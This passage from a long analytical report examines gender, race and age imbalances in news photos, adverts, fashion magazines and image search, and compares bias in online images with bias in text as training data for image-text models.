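News pictures show about two men for every woman, a slightly smaller imbalance than in the stories they illustrate. A dataset of news photographs would therefore contain a larger share of women than a dataset of the people in the articles, even if both came from the same newsrooms. Women's higher chance of being pictured isn't necessarily a sign of respect, since Macharia and colleagues also describe sexualised images.

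Women's share of the people in news stories varies a lot by topic. The figures for topics and jobs count everyone in the stories, pictured or not. In traditional news, women were 68% of the people in stories about beauty contests, fashion and cosmetic surgery, 36% in science and health, 22% in politics and 11% in team sports. On news websites, women were 54% of the people in stories about celebrities, arts and media.

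In traditional news, women were 32% of the doctors, dentists and health specialists, 25% of the lawyers and judges, 21% of the businesspeople, and 19% of the politicians and government spokespeople. Macharia and colleagues compare the figure for lawyers and judges with an International Bar Association study of 11 countries, in which women were 47% of lawyers and 38% of senior lawyers. The size of the gap again depends on the reference group, but 25% would be low even if journalists quoted only senior lawyers. However, the 11 countries are only a small part of the 94 in the news study.

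The reporter's gender also makes some difference. In traditional news, women were 29% of the people in stories by female reporters and 24% in stories by male reporters. On news websites, the gap was nine percentage points. Female and male reporters may cover different topics, which could explain part of these gaps.

Macharia and colleagues also conclude that gender inequality is greater in the news than in life. National measures of gender equality leave 65 to 75% of the variation between countries in news inequality unexplained, but this doesn't mean that journalists' choices cause that share of the gap in any one country.

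The project's only data on race is a broad count of ethnic, racial, religious and other minorities, who were 5% of the people in traditional news and 9% on news websites. There is no single population figure to compare these with, because which groups count as minorities differs from country to country. All the project's counts also cover just one day, so coverage of two wars or a football final could shift the numbers.

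### Advertising

A company can choose exactly who appears in its adverts, unlike a newspaper, which has to cover whoever won the election. Advertisers want people whom customers will admire or identify with, but can have narrow ideas about who that is. Ana Ceppi, an adviser on Hispanic audiences at the public relations firm Edelman, told Barnett that early in her career she rarely saw Latina women in marketing as anything but "maids, nannies or 'bombshells'".

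In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 300,000 images from fashion magazines, film and advertising. Only 14,184 of these are from a general sample of adverts. The researchers selected them from an existing public collection of over 64,000 adverts, keeping only those that showed people. An image classifier then labelled each person's perceived gender and race.

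White people accounted for 73.9% of the people in these adverts, and white women alone for 49.6%. So about two thirds of the white people were women, whereas about two thirds of the people in news pictures are men. White people were heavily over-represented compared with an equal split among the six racial groups in the analysis, which would give each group 17%. A comparison with a census would require knowing where each advert ran and who was supposed to see it. The researchers say the collection may be less representative than their other data.

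For a longer view of fashion, the researchers bought the US *Vogue* archive from 1970 to 2023, with 751 models on the covers and 41,222 in the inside pages. Fashion houses pay for many of the inside pages, while the magazine's editors choose the covers and the other pictures. White models appeared on more than 70% of the covers in every year but one between 1970 and 2016. Black models then became more common, and from 2019 to 2023 they appeared on more than a quarter of the covers. Inside the magazine, about 84% of the models over the whole period were white. White models also predominated in the adverts of each of the four fashion houses the researchers examined separately: Chanel, Gucci, Ralph Lauren and Valentino.

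White models appeared on 86% of *Vogue Japan*'s covers, 70% of *Vogue Thailand*'s and 65% of *Vogue Korea*'s. These figures are far above both an equal share and the white share of each country's population. Japanese fashion pictures used to train an image-text model would therefore not necessarily show many Japanese people.

In the US, films follow a similar trend to *Vogue*. In 12,907 American films, white actors' share of the roles peaked at 85% in 1996 and fell to 56% in 2023. Women's share peaked at 40.4% in 2019. Casting also affects who appears in advertising, because studios put the cast on posters, which end up on the web.

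The changes over time matter for training data because old pictures stay online. A 2024 crawl can collect film posters from both 1996 and 2023. Even if every advertiser and film studio switched to representative casting tomorrow, datasets that include older material would take years to become representative.

All the racial figures depend on software that assigns people to fixed groups, and such classifiers have problems with faces that aren't white. The *Vogue* gap is too large for ordinary errors to explain, but the figures for smaller groups are less certain. If the software mislabelled 2% of the white models in the US edition as Indian, that would add nearly 700 people to a group of only 369.

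### Image search mixes the sources

An image search engine indexes stock photos, news pictures, adverts and much else. A picture can appear in the results without anyone commissioning or buying it, but the engine's ranking determines which pictures people see first.

Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. They paid people to label the gender of the workers and compared the results with US labour statistics. They then dropped occupations with unclear pictures or too few usable ones, which left 45. Searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and many of the firefighters were dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers marked as male anyway.

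A summary by the University of Washington gives some of the largest gaps:

| Occupation | Women in image results, 2013 | Women in the US job, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 11% | 27% |
| Author | 25% | 56% |
| Telemarketer | 64% | 50% |

These are not typical. The two figures were within five percentage points of each other for nearly half of the occupations, including engineer and pharmacist. Matthew Kay said he was surprised at how good the results were.

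To find the overall pattern, the researchers fitted a curve to all 45 occupations. They modelled the odds that a picture shows a woman:

log [ q / (1 − q) ] = a + b (p − 0.5)

Here *p* is women's share of the job and *q* is their share of the pictures. The constant *a* measures a general lean towards one gender. When women are half of the workers, the last term disappears, and *a* alone determines their share of the pictures. The estimate of *a* was −0.26, which gives 0.77 women for each man, or about 44% women. (Kay and colleagues round this to 45%.) The 95% confidence interval runs from 39 to 48%, so the lean towards men is fairly small but unlikely to be due to chance.

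The curve also allows for exaggeration, where a job that is 75% male has pictures that are more than 75% male. It fitted the data somewhat better than a curve without exaggeration, but the evidence for exaggeration was weaker (p = 0.06). In male-dominated jobs, both effects lower the share of women in the pictures. In female-dominated jobs, they roughly cancel out, so the share of women in the pictures is close to the real one.

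Pew Research Center (2018) found a similar lean in more than 10,000 images from searches for 105 common jobs. It estimated that 60% of the people in the results were men, compared with 54% of the people who do those jobs in the United States. Women also tended to appear lower in the results than men, so anyone who looked only at the first row would see an even larger share of men.

The two studies covered different jobs in different years, so they can't show whether Google improved in between. In both, the researchers also chose the search terms. *Perceptions in Pixels*, a later study of image search, points out that most research in this area relies on hand-picked queries such as occupations. People search for many other things, and web pages use many other words.

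These studies describe the top-ranked search results, so they show what search users see. They are only a rough guide to the training data in LAION, because a crawler doesn't follow Google's order and can collect a picture that would have appeared on page 50 of the results.

### How the mix of sources changes what a model can learn

The simplest way to compare these sources is to run the same searches on each, and Singh, Chayko and colleagues (2020) came close to doing this in *Female librarians and male computer programmers?* They searched Twitter, Wikipedia, the *New York Times* website and Shutterstock for pictures of librarians, nurses, computer programmers and civil engineers, and compared the results with US labour statistics.

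Overall, women were over-represented as librarians and nurses and under-represented as programmers and engineers. According to a summary by Schumann, of Rutgers University, the stereotypes were strongest where algorithms did most of the selecting, as on Twitter. Images from Shutterstock and the *New York Times* contradicted them more often. The newspaper's results showed more female civil engineers and male nurses than the labour statistics would predict.

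This doesn't necessarily contradict the low share of women in the news worldwide, because one American newspaper isn't typical of 94 countries, and pictures of engineers are only a small part of what it prints. Reporting bias may also contribute, since a male nurse is unusual and could therefore make a better subject for a feature article. If so, a newspaper can show too few women overall and still show too many female engineers. The comparison covers only four occupations, so it can't establish how human and algorithmic selection differ in general.

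Differences between sources can also create associations that none of the sources has on its own. For example, an invented dataset might contain 1,000 news pictures and 1,000 adverts, each showing one person. Women appear in 33% of the news pictures and 60% of the adverts. Suppose that within each source, the share of women is the same whichever words accompany the picture.

| | News | Adverts | Whole dataset | Women's share |
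|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 1,000 (330 women) | 1,000 (600 women) | 2,000 (930 women) | 46.5% |
| Caption has "minister" | 100 (33 women) | none | 100 (33 women) | 33% |
| Caption has "smiling" | 100 (33 women) | 400 (240 women) | 500 (273 women) | 54.6% |

In the whole dataset, women appear with "minister" 29% less often than their overall share would predict, and with "smiling" 17% more often. A matching model could learn both associations. They arise because ministers appear in the news, smiles appear mostly in adverts, and women make up a larger share of the people in adverts than in news images. The picture editors didn't favour men more for ministers than for other news, and the advertisers didn't favour smiling women over other women.

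Suppose the developer removes half of the adverts at random. Women's overall share falls to 42%. The association with "minister" shrinks from −29% to −21%, although the pictures of ministers have not changed. The association with "smiling" grows from 17% to 21%. A researcher who compared the two versions without knowing about the adverts might think the developer had reduced one stereotype and strengthened another.

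Developers make decisions like this when they block websites. MONET's builders left out stock-photo sites, which could lower the share of women in general scenes if stock libraries show as many women as the counts suggest. The effect on MONET was probably small, because few images were blocked relative to the size of the finished dataset. Blocking a stock library's website also doesn't remove the copies of its pictures on customers' websites.

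## How people are shown once they appear

A set of pictures can contain as many women as men but show them very differently, which a count of who appears would miss. *Fifty Years of Advertising Images* (Mager and Helgeson, 2010) examined 3,212 adverts from seven US magazines published between 1950 and 2000. Women and girls made up 50.3% of the people in the adverts, but 88.4% of the people in suggestive poses.

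Some of these differences have no close equivalent in text. A photograph of a doctor always has a pose, a camera angle and framing chosen by the photographer or picture editor. Text has its own ways of portraying people, such as the choice of adjectives, but most sentences about doctors don't mention posture, and they rarely describe how much of the body is in view.

### How much of the person is face

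Psychologists measure one aspect of framing with the *face-ism index*:

face-ism index = height of the face / height of the visible body, including the face

The index is 1 for a picture that shows only a face, and it falls as more of the body comes into view. Suppose a photo shows a doctor from head to knees. Her face is 160 pixels high and the visible part of her body, face included, is 960 pixels high, so the index is 0.17. If an editor crops the photo just below her collarbones, her visible height drops to 320 pixels and the index rises to 0.50, even though her expression and the caption are the same.

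*Face-ism and Objectification in Mainstream and LGBT Magazines* (Cheek, 2016) summarises the early research. Archer and colleagues, who introduced the face-ism index in the 1980s, found lower values for women in magazines from twelve countries and in 600 years of art. When they showed people two versions of the same portraits, viewers rated the subjects as more intelligent and ambitious if the face took up more of the picture.

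Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, applied the index to image search. In March 2021 they ran 240 automated browsers from London, Ohio and California. The browsers searched Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex for "person", "woman" and "man", and for the same three words with "intelligent" in front. They collected the top 100 or so results each time, 30,043 images in all. The researchers dropped pictures with no face or several faces, measured the rest with Amazon's image recognition software and had an assistant check its labels.

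| Search engine | Women, "person" | Face-ism gap, "person" | Women, "intelligent person" | Face-ism gap, "intelligent person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 53%* | −0.06 | 30% | −0.20 |
| Bing | 32% | −0.03* | 28% | −0.04 |
| Baidu | 68% | −0.17 | 46%* | +0.05* |
| Yandex | 17% | +0.08 | 24% | +0.01* |

(A negative gap means that women's pictures showed less face and more body than men's. An asterisk marks a difference between women and men that was not statistically significant.)

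The shares of women are calculated from the study's odds ratios, which divide the odds of seeing a woman by the odds of seeing a man. When each picture shows one person, the odds ratio is the square of the ratio of women to men. Bing's odds ratio of 0.23 therefore means about two men for every woman, not the four given in the paper.

The proportion of women in a search engine's results did not predict how it framed them. On Google, a search for "person" returned about as many women as men, but the pictures of women showed more of the body. Baidu returned two women for every man and had the largest gap in framing for that query. Yandex returned very few women but showed more of their faces.

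When the query specified "woman" or "man", women's pictures still showed less face than men's on Google and Bing, and more on Yandex. Of the 24 comparisons of numbers and framing, Ulloa and colleagues count 13 that went against women, although their tables seem to support only 12. Four went against men. The results are less certain than the total of 30,043 images suggests, because only about 4,000 were distinct and the statistical tests counted a picture again when it came up in another place, browser or week. Also, Baidu and Yandex mainly serve Chinese and Russian users, who don't usually search in English.

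Results from magazines are similarly uneven. Cheek measured 918 photographs from four titles and found a clear gap only in *Newsweek*, where the average index was 0.58 for men and 0.47 for women. The averages in *Time* were 0.39 for men and 0.40 for women, and *The Advocate* and *Out*, which are for LGBT readers, showed no real gap. Cheek followed Archer's rules, which exclude athletes in action and people modelling clothes or cosmetics, so the results leave out much of fashion advertising.

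An overall average can also hide opposite gaps. Cheek describes a study of magazines from 2004 in which pictures of women and men showed similar amounts of face overall. But men's pictures showed more face among people in intellectual jobs, such as doctors and politicians, while women's showed more among athletes and construction workers.

AlDahoul and colleagues' counts give little support for their conclusion that film posters and adverts show women's full bodies more often than men's. Across posters in eleven languages, about 50% of the women and 48% of the men appear full-length. In the adverts, men appear full-length slightly more often than women, at 57% and 55%. Face-ism therefore seems to be present in some sources and absent or reversed in others, and a web crawl mixes them all.

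### Pose and role

The sociologist Erving Goffman studied subtler signals in his book *Gender Advertisements* (1979). According to *Images of Men and Women in Mobile Phone Advertisements* (Döring and Pöschl, 2006), he looked at hands, knees, gaze and position in nearly 400 adverts and argued that the adverts exaggerate real-life gender roles. He chose the adverts to illustrate his ideas, so they can't be used to estimate how common the poses are.

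Mager and Helgeson set out to count them. Two trained coders, a woman and a man, went through the 50 years of adverts and looked for four of Goffman's categories:

| Category | What Goffman expected | What the count found |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Women stroke or barely touch things, while men grip and use them | Women used the light touch more often, but men did not grip things more often |
| Function ranking | When a man and a woman do something together, he directs | Confirmed, but less common over time |
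| Ritualised subordination | Women lie down, bend a knee or tilt their heads | Confirmed, and more common over time |
| Licensed withdrawal | Women daydream, hide behind things or put their fingers to their mouths | Confirmed, with no clear trend |

The adverts from 1950 to 1960 showed 21 women and 9 men in subordinate poses per 100 adverts. Those from 1985 to 2000 showed 32 women and 10 men. These rates are per advert rather than per person, so the figure for women would also rise if adverts included more women.

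Per 100 adverts, the number of men shown directing someone else fell from 2.6 to 0.9 and the number of women from 1.3 to 0.3. Mager and Helgeson interpret the decline in men directing women as a move towards equality, but scenes in which one person directs another had mostly disappeared, and men still directed more often in the few that remained.

The seven magazines were not a random sample, and the adverts stop in 2000. To study newer material, AlDahoul and colleagues had GPT-4 Vision, a chat model that accepts images, describe how people were portrayed in posters and adverts, then searched the descriptions for words such as "commanding" or "meek". Men appeared in 89% of the adverts with a dominant portrayal, and women in 75% of those with a submissive one. In posters from all eleven languages, women were also more likely than men to be lying down.

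This method uses an image-text model to measure a bias that image-text models may share. If GPT-4 Vision is more likely to call a man "commanding" than a woman in the same pose, the adverts will look more stereotyped than they are. Three people checked the model's output and found it at least 81% accurate, but they could have the same stereotypes. It is easier to judge whether someone is lying down than whether they look submissive.

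### Sexualised portrayal

Sexualised images of both women and men became more common in the magazine adverts. Mager and Helgeson counted 2 women in suggestive poses per 100 adverts in the early period and 11 in the late one. For men, the number rose from 0.2 to 2. The ratio of women to men in these poses fell from about 11:1 to 5:1, but the absolute gap grew.

In the newer collection of adverts, women appeared in 95.5% of those with a sensual portrayal and men in 4.7%. These percentages don't measure what share of the women in all adverts are portrayed sensually.

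Early matching models learned something related. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested eight CLIP models from OpenAI and one that other developers had trained on LAION-400M. They used a set of standardised photographs of ten white women, each of whom posed with the same expressions in a black shirt and in a black bra. For each photograph, they computed how much closer it was to phrases with an emotion, such as "angry woman", than to the same phrases without it:

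s = average cosine with emotion phrases − average cosine with plain phrases

They then compared the two sets of photographs:

d = (average s in shirts − average s in bras) / standard deviation of s over all the photographs

For clearly angry expressions, seven of the nine models linked the emotion significantly more strongly to the women in shirts, with values of *d* up to 1.37 (by convention, 0.8 is large). Five did so for clearly sad expressions. For happy ones, two models showed the effect and one showed the opposite. A captioning program built on CLIP also used words for emotions less than half as often when the women wore only bras.

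All the photographs were of women, so this experiment shows an effect of clothing, not of gender. The effect matters for gender because pictures on the web show women in few clothes more often than men. The researchers didn't test whether CLIP also associates men less with anger when they are shirtless.

Another of their tests did compare women with men, using 20 ordinary photographs each of female and male doctors, and similar sets for scientists and chief executives. In seven of the nine models, photographs of female doctors were closer, relative to those of male doctors, to phrases such as "person to kiss" than to phrases such as "doctor" and "surgeon". The same was true of female executives in eight models and female scientists in three.

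The score subtracts one similarity from another, so this result has two possible explanations. CLIP may have associated the women more with sex, which would be sexualisation, or less with medicine, which would be a different bias.

These are among the earliest CLIP models, so the numbers don't describe current systems. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later tested CLIP with 374 words in ten categories of bias. They showed that examples of the harmful stereotypes they found were also present in a large image-text dataset used to train CLIP models.

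### Women look younger

Age is the best-measured difference in how people are portrayed, because a person's real age is often on record. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared the ages of women and men in almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from five large platforms, including YouTube and the film database IMDb. Women were younger on average on all five platforms.

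About half of the images came from the Google searches in Guilbeault's 2024 study, which covered 3,495 social categories. The people who labelled gender for that study also sorted the faces into seven age groups, from 0–11 to 75 and over. Women were 0.37 of an age group younger than men in ordinary searches and 0.29 younger when the search specified gender, as in "female doctor". The gap was 0.71 in Wikipedia's pictures. The groups cover different numbers of years, so these figures don't convert directly into years.

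To rule out the possibility that viewers just think women look younger than they are, the researchers used datasets of celebrities with known dates of birth and dated photographs. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in 451,562 images from IMDb, 5.4 years younger in images from Google and 3.3 years younger in images from Wikipedia. The most common age for women was in the twenties in all three datasets. For men, it was about 40 on IMDb and 50 on Google.

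The IMDb gap probably comes more from casting than from how photographers make people look. In American films, AlDahoul and colleagues found that actresses were 3.9 years younger than actors in the 1960s and 7 years younger in the 2000s. Men's careers also lasted five years longer than women's. A model trained on film stills would learn that women are younger than men, which is true of film stars.

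For ordinary jobs, the comparison is with the US census, which shows no clear age difference between working women and men since 2009. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to census occupations, grouped into five industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the study examined, but Google showed the men as older. Google also reversed the actual age order of women and men in production and services. In management, Google's age gap was larger than the census gap in every year.

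The comparison covers only whole industries because the census has no figures for age by gender within each occupation. If women entered medicine in large numbers only recently, female doctors could be younger on average than male ones, even though women and men are the same age on average across the workforce. In that case, search results for "doctor" that show younger women might be accurate. The industry figures show that Google's results are distorted overall, but not which jobs are affected.

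The researchers also report that the age gap is largest in jobs with high status and pay. The pattern is statistically clear but very weak. The gap has a correlation of 0.08 with people's ratings of a job's status and 0.11 with its median earnings, so each accounts for only about 1% of the gap's variation across jobs.

Seeing the pictures affected what people believed. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for a picture of someone in an occupation and then guessed the average age of people who do that job. Compared with a control group who had searched for things like apples and guitars, those who picked a woman guessed 1.75 years lower and those who picked a man guessed 0.64 years higher. Participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of the job as young may have been more likely to pick a woman.

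### Text links men with age too

Guilbeault and colleagues found a similar link between women and youth in language models, so the link in pictures is not strong evidence that image-text models learn a different bias. They used 50 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender to build a scale from female to male in GPT-2 Large, a text model from 2019. They built a scale from young to old in the same way and placed all 3,495 categories on both.

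The two scales correlated at *r* = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The categories at the young, female end included "intern" and "secretary", and those at the old, male end included "chairman of the board". Eight other models, from simple word embeddings to GPT-4, gave similar results.

The correlation of 0.87 and the age gap of a few years measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The correlation shows that the roles the model associates with men tend to be the ones it associates with older people. It would be just as high if the model associated female and male chairs of the board with the same age. The age gap comes from the image results, which compare the ages of the women and men themselves.

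In a test of ChatGPT, researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using female and male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. For the same occupation, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names. When the model chose the gender itself, the men were 1.3 years older than the women.

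It then scored the résumés, and older applicants did better, especially older men. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

Most sentences about a doctor can leave out the doctor's age, but a résumé can hardly avoid indicating the applicant's age because it includes dates for degrees and jobs. The age gap appeared when the model had to be specific about age, as an image generator has to be whenever it draws a face.

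The 1.6 years in résumés and the 6.5 years on IMDb describe different groups, invented job applicants and celebrities, so they don't show that pictures are four times as biased as text. GPT-4o mini also accepts images, so what it associates with a typical applicant may not come from text alone. GPT-2 Large was trained only on text, so it is better evidence that text alone can lead a model to associate men with older age.

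### Which differences are specific to images

Sexualised portrayal isn't limited to pictures either. Wolfe and colleagues cite earlier research on word embeddings which found that internet text associates women with sexual content and appearance, and men with engineering, sports and power. That leaves framing and pose as the clearest differences between the two kinds of training data:

| Feature | In pictures | In text |
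|---|---|---|
| Framing | Always present | Almost never mentioned |
| Pose, touch and gaze | Present whenever the body or face is visible | Present only if the writer describes them |
| Sexualised portrayal | Mostly of women in adverts | Women associated with sex and appearance |
| Age | Women younger in every source tested | Male roles associated with older people |

If an image generator draws female doctors as younger than male ones, it may have learned this from photographs, or its text encoder may have picked up the association from ordinary writing. We can't tell which from the image alone. If the generator instead shows the women from head to knees and the men from the shoulders up, photographs are the more likely source. However, the evidence on framing is much less consistent than the evidence on age.

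## Whether online images are more biased than online text

Two large studies of gender seem to conflict on whether online images are more biased than online text. In 2016, Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and colleagues found in *Women Are Seen More than Heard in Online Newspapers* that women made up a larger share of the faces in news pictures than of the people named in news articles. In 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues found a stronger lean towards men in Google's image results than in news text.

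Both results can be right because the two teams measured text differently. Jia's team counted people in both pictures and text. Guilbeault's team counted people only in the pictures, and for the text they measured how closely words are associated with men or women.

### Google's images and news text

Guilbeault and colleagues took their 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and downloaded the top 100 Google images for each in August 2020. They used the viewers' gender labels for the faces to give each category a score:

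image score = (male faces − female faces) / all faces

The score is −1 if all the faces are female, 0 if the numbers are equal and 1 if all are male. A score of 0.14 therefore means 57% of the faces are male.

For text, they used word embeddings trained on more than 100 billion words from Google News, collected up to 2013. They compared each category with five male words ("man", "his", "he", "male" and "boy") and five female ones ("woman", "her", "she", "female" and "girl"):

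text score = average similarity to the male words − average similarity to the female words

The raw text scores ran from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy". The researchers rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, like the image scores. The embeddings covered 2,986 of the categories.

| | News text | Google Images | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, 2,986 categories | 0.03 | 0.14 | Public opinion: about 0.11 |
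| Categories that lean male | 56% | 62% | |
| Average score, 685 occupations | 0 | 0.15 | US labour statistics: 0.08 |

(The figure for public opinion is calculated from the gaps in the study. It comes from 2,500 people who used a slider to show which gender they most expected in a category.)

The text and image scores correlated at *r* = 0.5. They broadly matched on which categories lean male, but each accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the other. The image scores were also further from zero, for both male-leaning and female-leaning categories. *Online Images Speak Louder Than Words When It Comes to Gender Stereotypes* (Reese, 2024) gives the example of software developers, where all the images showed men but the text descriptions included women.

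The comparison between images and labour statistics is the easiest to interpret, because both can be expressed as shares of people. On average, the occupations are 54% male in the statistics and 57.5% male in the images. Pew's earlier study of image search found a gap in the same direction. The gap between images and public opinion is smaller still, at 0.025 on a scale two points long.

The comparison between images and text is harder to interpret, partly because all the text came from news, while the images came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. The difference in bias could therefore be due to the source as well as the modality. However, Guilbeault and colleagues report that the result held with text models trained on other material, including Twitter and a random sample of the web.

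### News pictures and the articles they illustrate

Jia and colleagues took both images and text from 2,353,652 English-language articles, which they collected from the front-page feeds of more than 950 news outlets between October 2014 and April 2015. One program found the names of people in the articles and worked out their gender. Another looked for faces in each article's main image, which the outlet identifies in the page's code, and classified them as male or female.

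The programs found 2.2 million references to named people and 472,186 images with a face. Men made up 77.0% of the named people and 69.6% of the faces.

Women's share was higher in images than in text in over 96% of the outlets and in every topic except politics. In entertainment, women were 30.5% of the named people and 40.7% of the faces. In fashion, the only topic where they outnumbered men, the figures were 54.1% and 63.9%. The gap appears within topics, so it can't come only from editors using more portraits in the topics that cover more women.

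Classification errors could make the gap look larger than it is. When a group is well below half of the total, errors that are equally common in both directions push its measured share up towards 50%. The name program got the gender right 97.1% of the time, and the face program did so 96.4% of the time on a standard test set. If those rates also applied to the news data, correcting for the errors would give women about 21% of the names and 29% of the faces. News photos may be harder to classify than the test set, but the face program would have to mislabel about 16% of the faces for the gap to disappear.

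The rule for counting people could also contribute to the difference between images and text. The study counts an unnamed female nurse in a picture as a woman, but it doesn't count "a nurse said" in the text because the phrase contains no name. If women go unnamed in the news more often than men, the study would underestimate women's share of the people in the text.

The articles are more than ten years old, but in the hand counts from the 2025 Global Media Monitoring Project, women also made up a larger share of the people pictured than of the people in the stories.

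### How both results can be right

The two studies weight people differently. Jia's 2.2 million references were to 116,862 individuals, an average of about 19 each, so famous politicians and athletes count many times. Guilbeault's team counted each category once, so "harpist" counts as much as "politician".

The pictures also serve different purposes. Google returns pictures that match a word, while a news editor chooses one to suit a story. A newspaper might illustrate an article about a male minister with a photo of female protesters. This would raise women's share of news pictures even if every search result for "minister" showed a man.

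However, the most important difference is between representation and association. Guilbeault's image score measures representation, with equal shares as the reference point. The text score is closer to a measure of association, which depends on whether a word occurs with women more or less than other words do. A simpler measure of association makes the difference clear. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, define it as

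association with women = log [ P(word | near female words) / P(word | near male words) ]

Suppose "teacher" makes up one in every 1,000 words near female words such as "she", and the same share near male words such as "he". The ratio of the two shares is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so "teacher" has no gender association by this measure. But if the text mentions men three times as often as women, three quarters of the gendered words near "teacher" are still male.

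A hypothetical news site shows what happens when a researcher mixes the two kinds of measure. Its articles name 100 teachers, 77 men and 23 women, the same split as for everyone else in the articles. Its photographs show 70 male and 30 female teachers, also the same split as in all its photographs.

| | Men | Women | Score from counting people | Score from association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers in articles | 77 | 23 | 0.54 | 0 |
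| Teachers in photographs | 70 | 30 | 0.40 | 0 |

Jia's approach uses counts for both, so the articles lean further towards men (0.54) than the photographs (0.40). An approach like Guilbeault's uses an association score for the articles (0) and a count for the photographs (0.40), so the photographs lean further towards men. Using association for both would show no difference. The average text score of 0.03 therefore doesn't mean that Google News mentions almost as many women as men.

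Embedding scores can reflect how common a word is as well as its real associations. Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words in English Wikipedia, which removes any real association without changing how common each word is. In embeddings trained on the shuffled text, more common words still leaned male. In the Google News embeddings that Guilbeault and colleagues used, the 100 most common words leaned clearly male and rarer words leaned slightly female. Guilbeault and colleagues controlled for how common each category word is, but a score of zero still may not mean that the text is balanced.

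Valentini, Rosati and Blasi (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, recommend the simpler measure because it comes directly from word counts. A researcher can read it approximately as an odds ratio and calculate a confidence interval for it.

Wikipedia is a real example of the same reversal. Guilbeault's team repeated their comparison with Wikipedia's images, and Bri and Bayer (2024) quote the results in *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"*, a review for *The Signpost*, a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors. In text, 54 to 59% of the categories leaned male, depending on the version of the embeddings, compared with 80% in images. Of the faces in the images, 68% were male.

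When gendered words are counted, however, the text of English Wikipedia leans further towards men than the pictures do, as in Jia's news articles. Valentini and colleagues list how often 16 such words, including "he", "her" and "daughter", occur there. In total, the male words occur 24.8 million times and the female words 8.4 million times, so 75% of the occurrences are male.

The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because a long biography of one man can contain "he" a hundred times. The word counts also cover all of Wikipedia, while the pictures include only those linked to social categories.

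### Problems with putting text and images on one scale

Guilbeault's team used a technique called min-max normalisation to stretch the text scores. In its usual form it can move the zero point. Suppose raw scores run from −0.2 to 0.4, and a researcher rescales them to run from −1 to 1:

new score = 2 × (raw score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1

Rescaling male and female scores together can shift a neutral word's score from 0 to −0.33, so that it appears to lean female. Guilbeault and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the two sides separately, which keeps zero at zero. Their rescaling therefore doesn't change the share of categories that lean male.

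The method stretches male and female scores by different amounts. The most male word scored 0.33 and the most female one −0.42, so a raw score of 0.10 becomes about 0.30, while −0.10 becomes about −0.24. This makes the text look slightly more male than the raw scores do, so it can't explain the finding that images lean further towards men than text does.

This scaling is a bigger problem for the finding that associations are stronger in images, because two words determine how strong all the text scores look. If "guy" were not on the list and the next most male word scored 0.25, a raw score of 0.10 would become 0.40 instead of 0.30. The image and text scores also mean different things. An image score of 0.5 means that 75% of the faces are male, while a text score of 0.5 means roughly that a category is half as male as "guy". Any number of categories can score 1 in images if all their faces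 are male, but only the most male word can score 1 in text, unless there is a tie.

Having few faces per category can also make image scores look stronger. Ten faces from a balanced category will often split six to four or seven to three, and their score will be about 0.25 away from zero on average. Guilbeault's team started with 100 images per category, but not all had a usable face. The later study of age by Guilbeault and colleagues, which reused these images, had 161,484 images for 3,434 categories, or about 47 each. With 47 faces, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.12.

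The problem is worse for Wikipedia, where the same study had only about 12 images per category. But chance doesn't favour either gender, so it doesn't explain the average lean of 0.14 towards men.

Guilbeault and colleagues tested many of these possibilities. Their results held when they collected more images for each category, accounted for the number of faces or normalised the scores in other ways. They also held with other gendered words and several other language models, including BERT and GPT-3. Searches from five other cities, including Bangalore and Toronto, gave similar results.

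These checks address the concern about small numbers of faces well, and they make it unlikely that the result depends on one text model. They don't solve the problem of units, because each still compares a count of faces with a similarity between words.

Other researchers have mostly accepted the finding. Hofstra and Mulders (2024) endorse it in *Gender bias is more exaggerated in online images than in text*, a commentary in *Nature*, which also published the study. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), a review of the field, describes gender biases as "consistently stronger" in images than in text.

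Bri and Bayer are more critical. They point out that the text model for Wikipedia was trained mostly on newswire, which made up about 4.3 billion of its 5.6 billion words. The Wikipedia results therefore compare the encyclopedia's pictures largely with news text. They also question how much of the bias found in the main study comes from Google's selection rather than from the internet as a whole.

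In the comments below the review, one reviewer adds that calling every departure from 50% a bias makes little sense for words like "aunt" and "uncle". Guilbeault and colleagues did control for words that are gendered by definition, and their main claim is about the difference between images and text.

### Comparing patterns instead of levels

One way around the problem of units is to ask whether the same pattern appears in both text and images. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) did this in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, testing whether abstract words such as "justice" are more closely linked to men than concrete words such as "rock" are. They used people's ratings of how concrete each of 39,956 common English words is. They also collected about 300 Google images per word and had an image-text model, Llama 3.2 Vision, label the gender of the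 faces.

In text, the correlation between a word's concreteness and its association with men averaged −0.085 across 12 language models. In images, the correlation between concreteness and the share of male faces was about the same, at −0.07, among words whose images included at least one face. It was −0.22 when the researchers also included 4,043 words whose images had no faces, which they counted as 0% male. Concrete words are less likely to bring up pictures of people, so this choice makes them look less male.

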